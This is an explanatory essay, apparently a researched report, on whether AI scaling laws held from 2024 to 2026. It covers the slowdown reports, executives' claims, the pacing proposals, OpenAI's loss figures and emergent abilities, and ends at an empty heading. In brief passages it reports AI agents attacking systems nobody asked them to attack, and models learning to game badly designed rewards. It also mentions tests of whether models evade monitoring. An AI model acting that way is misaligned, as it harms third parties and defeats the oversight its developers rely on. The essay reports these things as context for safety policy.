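The first report of a slowdown was The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows* (2024). It reported that the number of people using AI products was soaring while the underlying models seemed to be improving more slowly, and that OpenAI and Google were changing their methods in response. Its main example was Orion, OpenAI's code name for its next large model. In May, Altman had told staff he expected Orion to be significantly better than the previous flagship, according to a passage quoted in Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*. Two more reports followed within days. Reuters published *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), and NDTV carried a story by Bloomberg.

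| Outlet | Company | Sources | What they described |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information | OpenAI | Employees who had used or tested Orion | A far smaller step than from GPT-3 to GPT-4; better at language, perhaps no better at coding |
| Reuters | "Major AI labs" | Three unnamed people, and Ilya Sutskever on the record | Delays and disappointing results in trying to beat GPT-4 |
| Bloomberg | OpenAI | Two unnamed people | Orion fell short on unfamiliar coding questions |
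| Bloomberg | Google | Three unnamed people | The next Gemini model was below internal expectations |
| Bloomberg | Anthropic | Two unnamed people | Trouble developing Claude 3.5 Opus; one said it improved by less than its size and cost warranted |

Some of these people may have spoken to more than one newsroom, so the reports may not be fully independent. In both accounts of Orion, though, the model was a smaller improvement than OpenAI had hoped for, and coding was its weak spot.

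Sources told Reuters and Bloomberg about problems with coding, cost and unmet expectations. Two of Bloomberg's sources attributed part of Orion's weakness at programming to a shortage of programming data. Neither outlet reported that any model's loss had missed its predicted value, and a model can match that prediction exactly and still disappoint on coding, cost and expectations. The reports were therefore good evidence against Altman's claim of precisely predictable gains in usefulness, but weak evidence against the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted.

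Some coverage went further than the sources. *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, in The Decoder, opened with the claim that language models seemed to have "hit a ceiling".

Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a rival account of Claude 3.5 Opus from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. On this account, Anthropic had finished the model and it had scaled as it should, but Anthropic kept it in-house to produce training data and judge answers for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prices make that plausible. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the older Opus and $15 for Sonnet, so if it could move most of the large model's ability into the medium one, it had little reason to sell the large one. Bloomberg's source said Claude 3.5 Opus was better, but not by enough to justify its size and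 running cost. The accounts differ on whether the model met expectations, but in both it worked and wasn't worth selling.

### "There is no wall"

On 14 November Altman posted on X, "there is no wall". He didn't say what he meant by a wall. He may have meant that loss was still falling, which Reuters and Bloomberg had not disputed, or that each new model would be as big an improvement as the last, which some of his own employees were contradicting when they spoke to reporters. The post claims there is no limit but gives no quantity or date, which makes it very hard to test.

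Anthropic answered Bloomberg by pointing to a five-hour podcast with Amodei released that week. In it, Amodei called "scaling laws" a misnomer because they are "empirical regularities" and "not laws of the universe". He said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain they would, much as he had told Patel in August 2023.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, responded to the reports by pointing to additional ways to scale, an argument he had begun making before they appeared. At a conference in India in October 2024, he said the industry had "discovered a second scaling law", meaning that a model gives better answers when it uses more inference compute, the computing power spent while answering. After the reports, on an earnings call on 20 November, he told investors that pretraining was still scaling and that there were now two further ways to scale. In January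 2025, he presented three scaling laws to a trade show audience: one for pretraining, one for post-training (all training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning) and one for inference.

The effect Huang described is real. Hu and Tong quoted Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds over a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer. Poker has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the example shows how large the effect can be in a favourable case. Hu and Tong also noted that Nvidia dominated the market for training chips but could face more competition in chips for inference, so Huang had a commercial reason to tell investors that the new laws added to the old one and did not replace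 it.

### Sutskever changes sides

The most damaging statement that month came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the earliest advocates of large-scale pretraining, who had left in 2024 to start a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. He told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued and that "everyone is looking for the next thing". As Obsolete pointed out, his company had far less money than its competitors, so he stood to benefit if money was no longer the way to win. But his record gives the statement some credibility, since he was disowning the approach that had made his reputation.

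In December 2024, he gave a talk at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, while accepting an award for a 2014 paper. He said that pretraining as people knew it would end. He argued that computing power keeps growing but the supply of text does not, because there is only one internet. He compared data to a fossil fuel. This argument is narrower than the one in Reuters. He predicted that one of the law's inputs would run short, which could slow a developer's progress even if the law remained true.

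In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research with much bigger computers. (A year earlier he had told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling, so the dates are not very reliable.) He said companies had liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He also thought models generalise far worse than people do, needing many more examples to learn something and applying it less reliably to new cases.

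Many listeners took the interview to mean that scaling had failed. A few days later Sutskever corrected them on X, saying that scaling the current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. LeCun had held a similar view in 2022. Sutskever and Altman agreed on the narrow point that more compute still brings gains.

### Altman's logarithm

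Altman made his boldest statement about scaling after the reports, in "Three Observations", an essay posted on his website on 9 February 2025. He first claimed that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, mainly training compute, data and inference compute. He wrote that it appeared one could "spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains", and that the scaling laws behind this were accurate over many orders of magnitude.

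Written as a formula, Altman's claim is I = a + b × log R, where I is intelligence, R is resources, and a and b are constants. With logarithms to base ten, every tenfold increase in resources adds b to intelligence. Going from $1 million to $10 million would therefore help as much as going from $10 billion to $100 billion, although the second step costs 10,000 times as much. Altman was now openly admitting diminishing returns per dollar. But a logarithm keeps rising without limit, whereas the loss in the Chinchilla formula approaches a floor.

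Altman's first observation follows from the scaling law if intelligence is the number of times a developer has halved the reducible loss. In the worked example at the start, each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves that loss. The absolute gains shrink, but the halvings continue without end, and their number grows with the logarithm of compute, as in Altman's formula. Nobody has shown that intelligence is this number. Altman gave no unit for intelligence and no value for b, so his formula can't be used to predict anything about a particular model.

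His other two observations were that the price of using AI of a given ability was falling about tenfold every year, and that the value of steadily rising intelligence was "super-exponential". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future. That conclusion depends on the claim about value, because steady gains at exponentially rising cost are a poor investment unless each gain is worth far more than the last. He offered no measurements to support the claim about value.

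### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3

Eighteen days later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which Altman had already identified as Orion. Fortune (2025) reported that he called it the first AI that "felt like talking to a thoughtful person" and warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". OpenAI's announcement emphasized more natural conversation, what its testers judged to be better emotional intelligence, and fewer invented facts. Some of these claims may well have been true, but the improvements they described were very different from predictable help with hard problems.

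According to Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking training runs, the GPT-4.5 team trusted the model's loss on material kept out of training, such as OpenAI's internal code, more than public benchmarks, which a model may have partly memorised. This was sensible for a laboratory, but it didn't help the public, who had been promised new abilities and could not see the loss on OpenAI's private code.

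In April 2025 OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API in July, because the newer GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many tasks at a much lower cost. OpenAI had introduced GPT-4.5 as its largest model, and developers could build on it for less than five months.

GPT-5 followed in August. OpenAI described it as its smartest, fastest and most useful model, with thinking built in, and Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD. OpenAI was no longer promoting size. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer attributed this to two temporary causes: OpenAI did not have enough chips to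 commit so many to one run, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. On that reading, the growth of pretraining had paused until new data centres were ready.

After GPT-5, critics could say that OpenAI had stopped using the approach it had said would keep working. OpenAI could answer that the model was better anyway and that its reasoning was another kind of scaling.

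When Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, defended scaling through pretraining. Answering Sutskever, he wrote on X that the improvement came from better pretraining and post-training, and that the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen. He saw "No walls in sight!" Gemini 3 was evidence that pretraining could still improve models. But better pretraining can mean more compute, better text or better methods, and Google published neither the compute nor the loss, so outsiders could not tell how much of the jump came from scale.

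### The promise becomes a warning

In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a long essay on the risks of powerful AI. He wrote that public opinion kept swinging between talk of AI hitting a wall and talk of breakthroughs, while the models' abilities improved smoothly. He said that if this exponential improvement continued, which was not certain, AI would surpass people at essentially everything within a few years. This was both a forecast and a warning, but he was not yet asking the industry to slow down.

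In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Training would continue throughout. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn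 much about the dangers from them.

His first reason changes the argument about scaling as well as the tone. In 2018 OpenAI attributed progress to rising spending on chips, which a shortage of money or electricity would slow. If AI itself now produces many of the better methods, progress could speed up without larger budgets.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quoted Altman as agreeing. In November his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more technical proposal in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published OpenAI's loss figures for models back to GPT-3.5 and tied new abilities to particular levels of loss, but stressed that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which level. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and it is the figure OpenAI reports. Pachocki proposed that developers commit to "common limits, based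 on perplexity and other measurements", as Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with 'perplexity' as key safety metric* quoted him, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone was a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He also warned that AI could set off a rapid series of advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027".

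On 30 November both chief executives published again. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for a law with speed limits on AI that improves itself, but still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, and asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. "It is not a natural position for me to be excited about," Altman wrote on X, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)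 reproduced. OpenAI also said that in September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work.

Kaplan (2026), by then Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but argued that it made a poor limit on its own because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, a later and more capable OpenAI reasoning model. Developers might also game the measure, or rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed his preferred alternatives, including capability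 tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before a laboratory uses a new model to develop the next.

Pachocki had conceded that reasoning gains do not show up in the loss. He and Kaplan disagree about what later training does. Pachocki sees it mostly as drawing out abilities that pretraining has already created, so a limit on pretraining would control those abilities at their source. If reinforcement learning adds substantial abilities of its own, a developer could comply with Pachocki's limit and still build something dangerous. Although Kaplan is the scientist best known for scaling laws, he argues against relying on loss. His argument follows from how much the meaning of "scaling" had broadened since 2020.

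How seriously to take the warnings depends partly on what the developer gave up by issuing them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and listed its shares eleven days before the second one. It added that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, as a business risk. Anthropic's prospectus also stated that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", a line that Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, highlighted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. An outside review by the nonprofit METR found Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But the delay was probably real, since even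 Tech Trenches acknowledged that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Warning that a product may become too powerful also advertises it, whether or not the warning is sincere.

For Altman this was a large change. In 2024 he had given the public a reason to want more scale, and two years later he was asking how much smarter than people AI should be allowed to become. Amodei's message changed less, since he had been warning about the dangers for years, but his advice was new. Neither man had lowered his forecast. But a warning needs less confidence than a promise, so a listener can accept what they said in 2026 without believing the promises of 2024. A 10 per cent chance of runaway progress might justify costly precautions, but a 10 per cent chance of large gains would not justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

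### Is the wider claim harder to refute?

In 2020, critics could have said scaling had failed if loss stopped falling when bigger models were trained on more text with more compute. Once "scaling" also covered reinforcement learning and inference compute, disappointing results in one area could be offset by success in another. GPT-4.5 was weak evidence for scaling pretraining, but o1 was doing well and could be cited as evidence that scaling still worked. Altman's formula makes this easy because it adds several kinds of resources together without specifying how much each one counts.

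Pachocki's proposal has a similar weakness. He acknowledged that nobody knows the floor below which loss cannot fall. Near that floor, he wrote, progress on perplexity will appear to slow, but "smaller gains on perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in model intelligence" (quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*). He may be right, since this is the same idea as counting halvings, and Henighan and colleagues found something like it with small images. But unless someone measures intelligence separately, a slowdown in the fall of loss could not count as evidence against progress, even though a steady fall would count as evidence for it.

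Developers can answer that they did not invent the new kinds of scaling to explain away bad news, since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and Huang announced his second law in October, both before the reports. This defence is good but incomplete, because Bloomberg's sources said Orion was already falling short in late summer, so people inside OpenAI may have known. Older evidence makes a better defence. OpenAI's 2018 chart ended with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by reinforcement learning, and Amodei has described his 2017 hypothesis as covering any training goal that can absorb more compute, with next-word prediction as one example. On this account, "scaling" only later came to mean pretraining alone, because the famous curves of 2020 and 2022 happened to be about pretraining.

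Developers also say that the newer kinds of scaling have their own measured curves. Where they do, the broader claim can be split into separate claims and each can be tested. It is harder to test when a speaker combines them, and harder still if better methods also count as scaling. Kaplan wrote in his December reply that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. IT之家 reported his disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, under a tenth of what the old trend implied for GPT-5 a year earlier. If "scaling" includes algorithmic progress, as it did when de Freitas used the word in 2022, the claim is little more than a prediction that AI research will keep succeeding.

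The calls for limits have made part of the claim easier to check. A limit has to be stated as a number, and within two weeks of Pachocki's post, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had published loss figures of a kind laboratories rarely share. Microsoft used OpenAI's test text and split it into tokens the same way, so outsiders can compare the two companies' figures directly.

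## Has prediction error kept falling as the scaling laws said?

The narrowest claim behind the public promises is that a curve fitted to smaller models will predict a large model's loss. Developers have tested this by forecasting the loss of a large training run before it finished, and their forecasts have been close. But the openly documented tests used less compute than GPT-3 did in 2020. In late 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic published loss figures for the leading commercial models without disclosing the compute used to train them, so outsiders can't tell whether those models follow a scaling law.

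### Forecasts made before the result

OpenAI's engineers forecast GPT-4's loss with the formula L = aC^b + c, which they fitted to much smaller models built by the same methods. C is compute, and c is the irreducible loss. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The engineers made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using its partial results, and measured the loss on OpenAI's own code, which they had kept out of the training text.

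This extrapolation covered a factor of at least 10,000 in compute, and it worked. But OpenAI gave the compute only as fractions of GPT-4's total and published no values for a, b or c. It also announced the forecast and the result together in March 2023, so readers couldn't verify that the forecast came first.

Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has since run a test without these drawbacks. Will Held described it in "Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit". Marin trained a series of models called Delphi at increasing compute budgets. At each of the lower budgets, the team trained models of several sizes to find the one with the lowest loss, then fitted a curve through the best results. Before the run at the highest budget, it registered a forecast of the loss. That run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using about 10^23 FLOP. According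 to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run itself and came within 0.2 per cent of the final loss.

An error of 0.2 per cent is small even compared with the expected fall in loss, which matters because a loss that hardly changed would be easy to predict. For models with Delphi's ratio of tokens to parameters, the Chinchilla formula roughly estimates that the loss falls from 2.46 to 2.02 as compute grows 300-fold to 10^23 FLOP. An error of 0.2 per cent is about 0.004, or about 1 per cent of that fall.

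That is much better than Mlodozeniec and Frei's results would suggest. Their equally good fits disagreed about compute by a factor of at least 14 when extrapolated the same distance. By the Chinchilla formula, an error of that size at Delphi's scale would shift the loss by 5 per cent or more. They fitted curves to other people's published runs, whereas Marin designed its runs for forecasting. Careful design probably explains much of the difference, though a single good forecast can't rule out luck. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used twelve budgets from the Delphi ladder, starting at 3 × 10^18 FLOP. Each of the lower budgets had three models trained from different random seeds, but the top budget had only one.

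Marin repeated the exercise with a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model had 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion were active at a time, and its training again used 10^23 FLOP. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gave the registered forecast as 2.252, and the finished model's loss was lower. Strictly speaking, the forecast missed, since a test of whether such curves can be trusted should count errors in both directions.

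Both Marin runs used about a sixth of the compute that DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. They are good evidence that a careful team can forecast the loss of a run a few hundred times larger than its small runs. They provide no direct evidence about runs a thousand times larger, the scale at which commercial developers work. They also concern only loss, and Van Adrichem and colleagues point out that scores on hard tests are much less predictable.

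### OpenAI publishes its losses

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its loss figures on Sunday 22 November. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on held-out code from its internal codebase.

The table lists the OpenAI figures that have appeared in text and one from Microsoft. The values for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the model at 0.76 come from OpenAI's announcement, and those for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 come from Kaplan's reply, as IT之家 reported it. The last column converts each loss into the equivalent number of equally likely next tokens, assuming natural logarithms.

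| Model | Released | Loss of its base model | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o1 | Late 2024 | about 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 2026 | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| The OpenAI model that began solving open mathematical problems | 2026 | about 0.76 | 2.14 |

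These losses are far below Chinchilla's 1.94, but the comparison means little because the test text is different. Code follows strict rules and is repetitive, so it is easier to predict than prose.

The loss fell quickly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then stayed nearly level, except for GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz read OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and a renewed fall starting with GPT-5.3.

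GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ by only 0.002, as one would expect if OpenAI built all three on the same base model or on closely related ones. If so, the flat stretch contains fewer pretraining runs than dots. It would mostly show that OpenAI was releasing new products without a better base model, and would be weak evidence of how the loss changes when a developer trains a much larger model.

Microsoft's figure, measured on the same code, comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division. He put MAI-2 Base in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He called Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test text a special case and suggested that companies might in future compare losses per byte of text, which would not require a shared tokenizer.

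The curve that Kaplan published for Anthropic also falls over time and has a flat stretch. According to IT之家, pretraining loss hardly changed across Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), the model known as Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Readers can compare the shape of Anthropic's curve with OpenAI's, but the same value may not mean the same thing on both.

### Seven years of progress in one

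METR analysed OpenAI's figures within two days. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

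At the new rate, the loss falls as much in one year as it did in seven at the old rate. It would fall by about 0.12 in the nine months between the breakpoint and OpenAI's announcement, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. The fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, until about the start of 2030.

However, the old rate averages two very different periods. The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which is more than the first line falls in three years. It then fell by less than 0.01 from GPT-4 to o3, over about two years. If we measure the old rate from GPT-4 onward, the loss barely fell before 2026, and the acceleration looks even greater than sevenfold. But the 2026 rate may be no faster than the rate from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, because OpenAI released those two models less than a year apart and a fall of 0.08 takes about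 six months at the 2026 rate. The 2026 acceleration therefore looks at least partly like a return to an earlier pace after a long pause.

The second line is also based on only a handful of models, all from one year. OpenAI expects more new abilities when its models reach losses between 0.68 and 0.70. From a loss of 0.76, they would get there in about five or six months at the 2026 rate, or in roughly three to four years at the old rate. But the steep line can't continue for long, because it would reach zero in just under five years, and a loss of zero would mean predicting every token of a programmer's code with certainty. OpenAI does not expect that to be possible, Mint reported.

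### Why did it speed up?

One explanation is that OpenAI stopped scaling up pretraining for about two years and then resumed. This fits the flat stretch well and matches the pause in pretraining that Transformer described after GPT-5. In December 2024, Understanding AI reported that leading laboratories, not only OpenAI, had spent the year releasing smaller models with surprisingly strong performance instead of bigger ones that were dramatically better. Google said its mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro performed about as well as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its previous top model.

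A smaller model that matches a larger one is progress, but it doesn't appear on a chart of loss against date. If a developer uses better methods to make models cheaper, the loss stays level while the cost of reaching it falls. When the developer then uses those methods to improve quality, several years of accumulated improvement can appear at once.

A second explanation is that several research advances reached OpenAI's products at about the same time. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI, in a footnote to its announcement, attributed the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute. OpenAI didn't say how much each contributed. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used little training compute, which suggests that research can matter a great deal.

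The third possibility is that AI helped to design the better models. OpenAI credited automation with only part of the acceleration, but added that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. The timing counts against this as an explanation for how the acceleration began. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in March 2026 its agents completed an estimated 23 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, rising to 46 per cent by October. A model released in February must have been mostly designed and pretrained before then, when the agents were presumably even weaker than in March.

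AI help is more plausible as a cause of the later gains. In October the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. But the agents still succeeded at only 35 per cent of tasks that involved launching a training run, compared with 79 per cent of those that involved monitoring one. These figures count only what agents finished on their own, so they may leave out a good suggestion that a researcher then developed. One such suggestion could affect the loss more than many completed tasks, but nobody has published a measurement of this effect.

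### Could the bend be an artefact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reported this worry and doubted it, but he noted that OpenAI had admitted the amount of held-out text was small. He also mentioned a concern about the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

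The change matters because OpenAI reports the average error per token. The newer tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens instead of 100,000, so it tends to divide the same text into fewer, longer pieces, which are harder to predict. If it divided OpenAI's code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 under the old tokenizer, and a real improvement of 0.05 over GPT-4 would look like almost none. If OpenAI didn't correct for the switch, error may have fallen more during the flat years than the reported figures suggest. The switch came in 2024, though, so it can't by itself account for a steep fall in 2026.

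The small size of the test set matters less than it might seem, because every model predicted the same text. Unusually easy code would have lowered all of their losses together. The sample is too small to draw conclusions from the 0.002 difference in loss between o1 and o3, but the fall during 2026 was dozens of times larger.

A change in the training text is harder to dismiss. If developers trained their 2026 models on a larger share of code, the loss on code could fall much faster than the loss on novels or medical papers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Because the training text varied, they judged that loss on one fixed set of text would not be a fair measure and used benchmark scores instead. OpenAI has changed its training data many times since GPT-3.5, and its chart has the same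 weakness.

Microsoft's result offers some reassurance, because a model from another company also scored well below GPT-4.5 on OpenAI's code. But Microsoft works closely with OpenAI and may have made similar choices about training data. Anthropic's falling curve is more independent evidence. An artefact could well have exaggerated the bend in OpenAI's curve, but it probably did not create all of it.

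The evidence suggests the flat years were mainly due to a pause in pretraining. For 2026, it points to both more compute and better methods, with AI contributing more towards the end of the year. OpenAI's figures don't show how much each contributed.

### The missing compute

OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis, but a scaling law relates prediction error to compute, so the chart can't confirm or refute the law. If a developer keeps its compute and methods the same for three years, the law predicts that error will stay flat over that time. If the developer then multiplies its compute by 50, the law predicts that error will fall suddenly.

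Outsiders also cannot calculate the compute from the loss. A hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the reducible loss, the part above the floor, in the worked example at the start. The table below applies that rule to the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, using four guesses at the floor for OpenAI's code.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss at 0.91 | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Implied growth in compute |
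|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 3 times |
| 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 10 times |
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 80 times |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 300 times |

The same two losses could reflect a modest increase in spending or an enormous one. The halving rule comes from a model of ordinary text trained with 2022 methods, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the right exponent for its code. A scaling law also describes only one training recipe, so a developer with a better recipe could reach 0.76 with much less compute than the last column implies.

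OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing the pretraining compute, parameters and tokens for each base model, and by marking which products share one. Publishing losses per byte on several kinds of text would help readers rule out the tokenizer and a larger share of code as explanations. To separate the effect of scale from that of research, the company could train one series of small models of increasing size with its 2023 methods and another with its 2026 methods, then compare their losses at equal compute. The best test of the law itself would be to repeat the forecast OpenAI made for GPT-4, but publish it before the training run ends. Marin has shown that this is practical for an open project. A commercial laboratory that plans its large runs this way would already have most of the numbers, though it has an obvious reason to keep them from competitors.

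### What people were saying during the flat years

OpenAI's leaders made some of their most confident statements about scale while the prediction error, or loss, of their released models was barely falling. Altman wrote in September 2024 that deep learning "got predictably better with scale", and he posted "there is no wall" that November. At both times, OpenAI's best released base model had a loss of about 0.904, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023.

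Altman had information that the public lacked, since Orion already existed by late summer if Bloomberg's sources were right. Orion became GPT-4.5 and reached a loss of 0.876. That was OpenAI's first clear improvement in loss since GPT-4, so his claim that scale still helped had some support. But the loss fell by about 0.03 from GPT-4, less than half the 0.08 drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This is consistent with what employees told reporters, that the step was smaller than previous ones. A smaller step may still have been exactly what OpenAI's scaling law predicted, but the company has not published a forecast for GPT-4.5 to compare with the result.

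Sutskever's remark to Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued accurately described the products people could use in November 2024 but, given GPT-4.5, was too strong a claim about pretraining itself. A year later, he declared the age of scaling over in an interview, about three months before the breakpoint that Cotra and Denain found. The timing is less embarrassing for him than it first appears, because he had also called for a return to research, and OpenAI named long-term research as one of the two main causes of the fall that followed.

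OpenAI's products improved a great deal during the flat years. Mowshowitz attributed almost all of that progress to post-training and the move to reasoning models, which a base model's loss does not measure. Altman was therefore right that AI was getting better, but for most of this period the improvement did not come from the kind of scaling that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020. OpenAI's staff could see this in their own loss figures, but the public could not see it until November 2026.

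## Does lower prediction error bring the promised abilities?

Altman promised the public AI that would get better at solving hard problems, but OpenAI could precisely predict a model's loss, which is its average error per token. Lower loss tends to bring better abilities, though a developer who knows the next model's loss to three decimal places still can't say which new things it will be able to do.

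### From a token to a whole answer

Suppose an exam question has a ten-token answer and earns credit only if all ten tokens are right. If the model's loss on each token is L, it gets each one right with probability e^(-L) and all ten with probability e^(-10L). L halves with each row of the table below. In the worked example at the start, halving the reducible loss took about 100 times the compute.

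| Loss per token | One token right | Ten-token answer right | Hundred-token answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% | practically 0 |
| 0.40 | 67% | 2% | practically 0 |
| 0.20 | 82% | 14% | practically 0 |
| 0.10 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.025 | 98% | 78% | 8% |

Single-token accuracy improves by smaller and smaller steps. The ten-token score stays near zero for two rows and then climbs from 2 to 61 per cent over the next three, while the hundred-token score barely rises. On a test of 100 ten-token questions, the first model would score zero about 97 per cent of the time, so it would usually be indistinguishable from a model with no ability.

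Those three rows span a millionfold increase in compute, however, and no developer makes a jump that large from one model to the next. When an ability appears within a single generation, the error on the tokens that matter for it has probably fallen much faster than the average error. If those tokens are rare, the average barely changes. For example, if one token in a thousand decides whether a program works, and the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.5, the model goes from getting 5 per cent of them right to 61 per cent, but this lowers its average loss by only 0.0025.

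### Emergent abilities

Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) lists Wei and colleagues (2022) among several teams that reported test scores changing unpredictably as models grew. Rylan Schaeffer and two of his co-authors had responded to those reports in 2023, arguing that the jumps can come from how researchers measure ability. All-or-nothing scoring makes steady improvement look like a sudden late jump, and a test with too few questions can't detect a small chance of success. Much of the jump disappears when the scoring gives credit for each correct token.

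That reply partly explains what happens inside the model, but it is less useful to someone who needs the ability. A program with one wrong token may not run, so its user cares about the all-or-nothing score. Some jumps may also have causes beyond the choice of score. Du and colleagues (2024), whom Schaeffer and his co-authors cite, concluded that task performance becomes predictable only once the loss falls below a threshold.

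### Multiple choice

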